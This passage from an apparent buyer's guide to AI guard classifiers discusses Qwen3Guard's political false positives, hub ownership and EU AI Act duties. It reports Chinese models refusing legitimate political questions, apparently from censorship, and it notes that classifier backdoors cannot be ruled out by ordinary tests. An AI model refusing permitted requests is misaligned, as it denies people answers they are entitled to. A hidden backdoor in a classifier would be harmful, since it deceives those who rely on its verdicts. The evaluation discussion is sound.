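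Qwen3Guard's written policy doesn't explain these errors. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "Politically Sensitive Topics" as the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about governments, history or public figures, so a neutral statement doesn't meet the definition.

The training labels are a possible cause, because Qwen used its own general models to produce many of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a smaller general model from the same family, declined to explain the significance of June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinese law requires companies to filter content, which gives developers a reason to train models to refuse such questions. If the labelling models behaved similarly, the classifier could have learned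 this behaviour from their labels, but nobody has shown that it did.

In Qwen3Guard's favour, it had the highest F1 score of the existing guards in the Taiwanese test. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 7.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard, which was using Llama Guard's policy instead of one written for it. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 harmful prompts. However, Chu and colleagues were testing their own competing guard, on labels their team had set. The 18 errors don't give a false-positive rate for political text, because that depends on how many harmless political prompts were in the test.

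Most other evidence on Chinese models concerns chatbots. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise people. Three of the models could also be asked to classify such criticism, and they correctly identified it as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the refusals. For the same reason, a classifier may not flag everything that a related chatbot refuses to discuss.

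*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested chatbots on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China and attributed part of the low compliance of two Chinese labs' chatbots to political censorship rather than safety training.

Definitions of political harm can be much broader than Qwen's. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, lists "subversive political advocacy" as a harm, and its definition includes action plans to fundamentally change a political system. A campaign to replace a monarchy with a republic could fall under it. A buyer should read the definitions in any guard's policy, wherever its publisher is based.

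### What local testing can settle

People who defend using Chinese models reply that a buyer can test downloaded weights and cut them off from the network. This is a good answer for data protection, because a copy of Qwen3Guard on a server with no route to the internet can't send customers' messages to Alibaba. The answer is stronger for the standard version than for the streaming version, which needs Qwen's custom code to load.

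Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* identified features in Qwen3-8B that correspond to Chinese government narratives. Strengthening these features made the model produce the narratives in response to a neutral question about what was on its mind.

Isolation doesn't correct a biased verdict, however, and ordinary tests can't rule out a backdoor in either a Chinese or an American classifier. There is no public evidence for the suspicion that Qwen3Guard contains one. A buyer may still worry more about the Chinese government's power over Alibaba, but that is a judgement about motives, which accuracy tests can't settle.

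A buyer can measure political bias with pairs of messages, such as a request for a speech by Taiwan's president and the same request for France's. A news site should do this before using Qwen3Guard, but the bias matters much less to a bank whose customers ask about payments. Qwen3Guard names a category with its verdict, so an application could also allow messages flagged only as "Politically Sensitive Topics". The buyer should test this, because the model may put some political messages in another category.

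### Who will own Hugging Face?

NVIDIA announced on September 3, 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of December 4, the deal still needed clearance from regulators, and NVIDIA still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, and whether NVIDIA could use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

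If the deal goes through, NVIDIA will own Hugging Face, the hub where many buyers look for classifiers, and will also offer its own classifiers there. It has already released more than 500 models on the hub. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the hub will stay open to every developer's models and support rival chips, and that nobody will have to use NVIDIA's hardware. The company's official filing includes commitments on openness and rival chips but not the promise about NVIDIA's hardware, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026).

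These promises don't cover how the hub ranks search results or which models it recommends. If a search for prompt-injection classifiers put NVIDIA's models first, a buyer might never look at Meta's. There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans to do this.

The hub's owner also decides which models to remove, and it doesn't always explain its decisions. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up. It didn't answer questions about the difference, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

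A buyer can depend less on the hub by keeping an internal mirror and by drawing up the shortlist from several sources. A second hub helps only partly. Qwen3Guard is also available on ModelScope, but Alibaba both runs ModelScope and develops Qwen, so that hub's owner also publishes a competing classifier.

### Which legal duties stay with the buyer?

Apache 2.0 provides the work without any warranty, so a buyer whose classifier fails will probably have no claim against the publisher. Using a free model doesn't reduce the buyer's duties to customers and regulators.

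The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A bank that builds an assistant from downloaded models and launches it under its own name is probably both, even if it trained none of the models. As a provider, it has to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

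The duties are heavier for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only lists a customer's payments is probably not high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The bank should confirm the date in the current consolidated text.

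Using an open-source component can leave the bank with more work. Article 25 normally requires a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. The article exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A bank that put an Apache-licensed guard in a credit-scoring system might therefore have to run its own tests to get the missing evidence.

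A company can face regulatory action over its use of a classifier that someone else built. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, even though one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and that employees had confronted innocent customers after false matches. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

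The case involved faces, not text, and the settlement didn't set a general rule for guard models. The commission also has no authority over most banks, which answer to other regulators. But it could take a similar view of the gaming forum if the forum had never tested its classifier but told parents that it screened every message for abuse.
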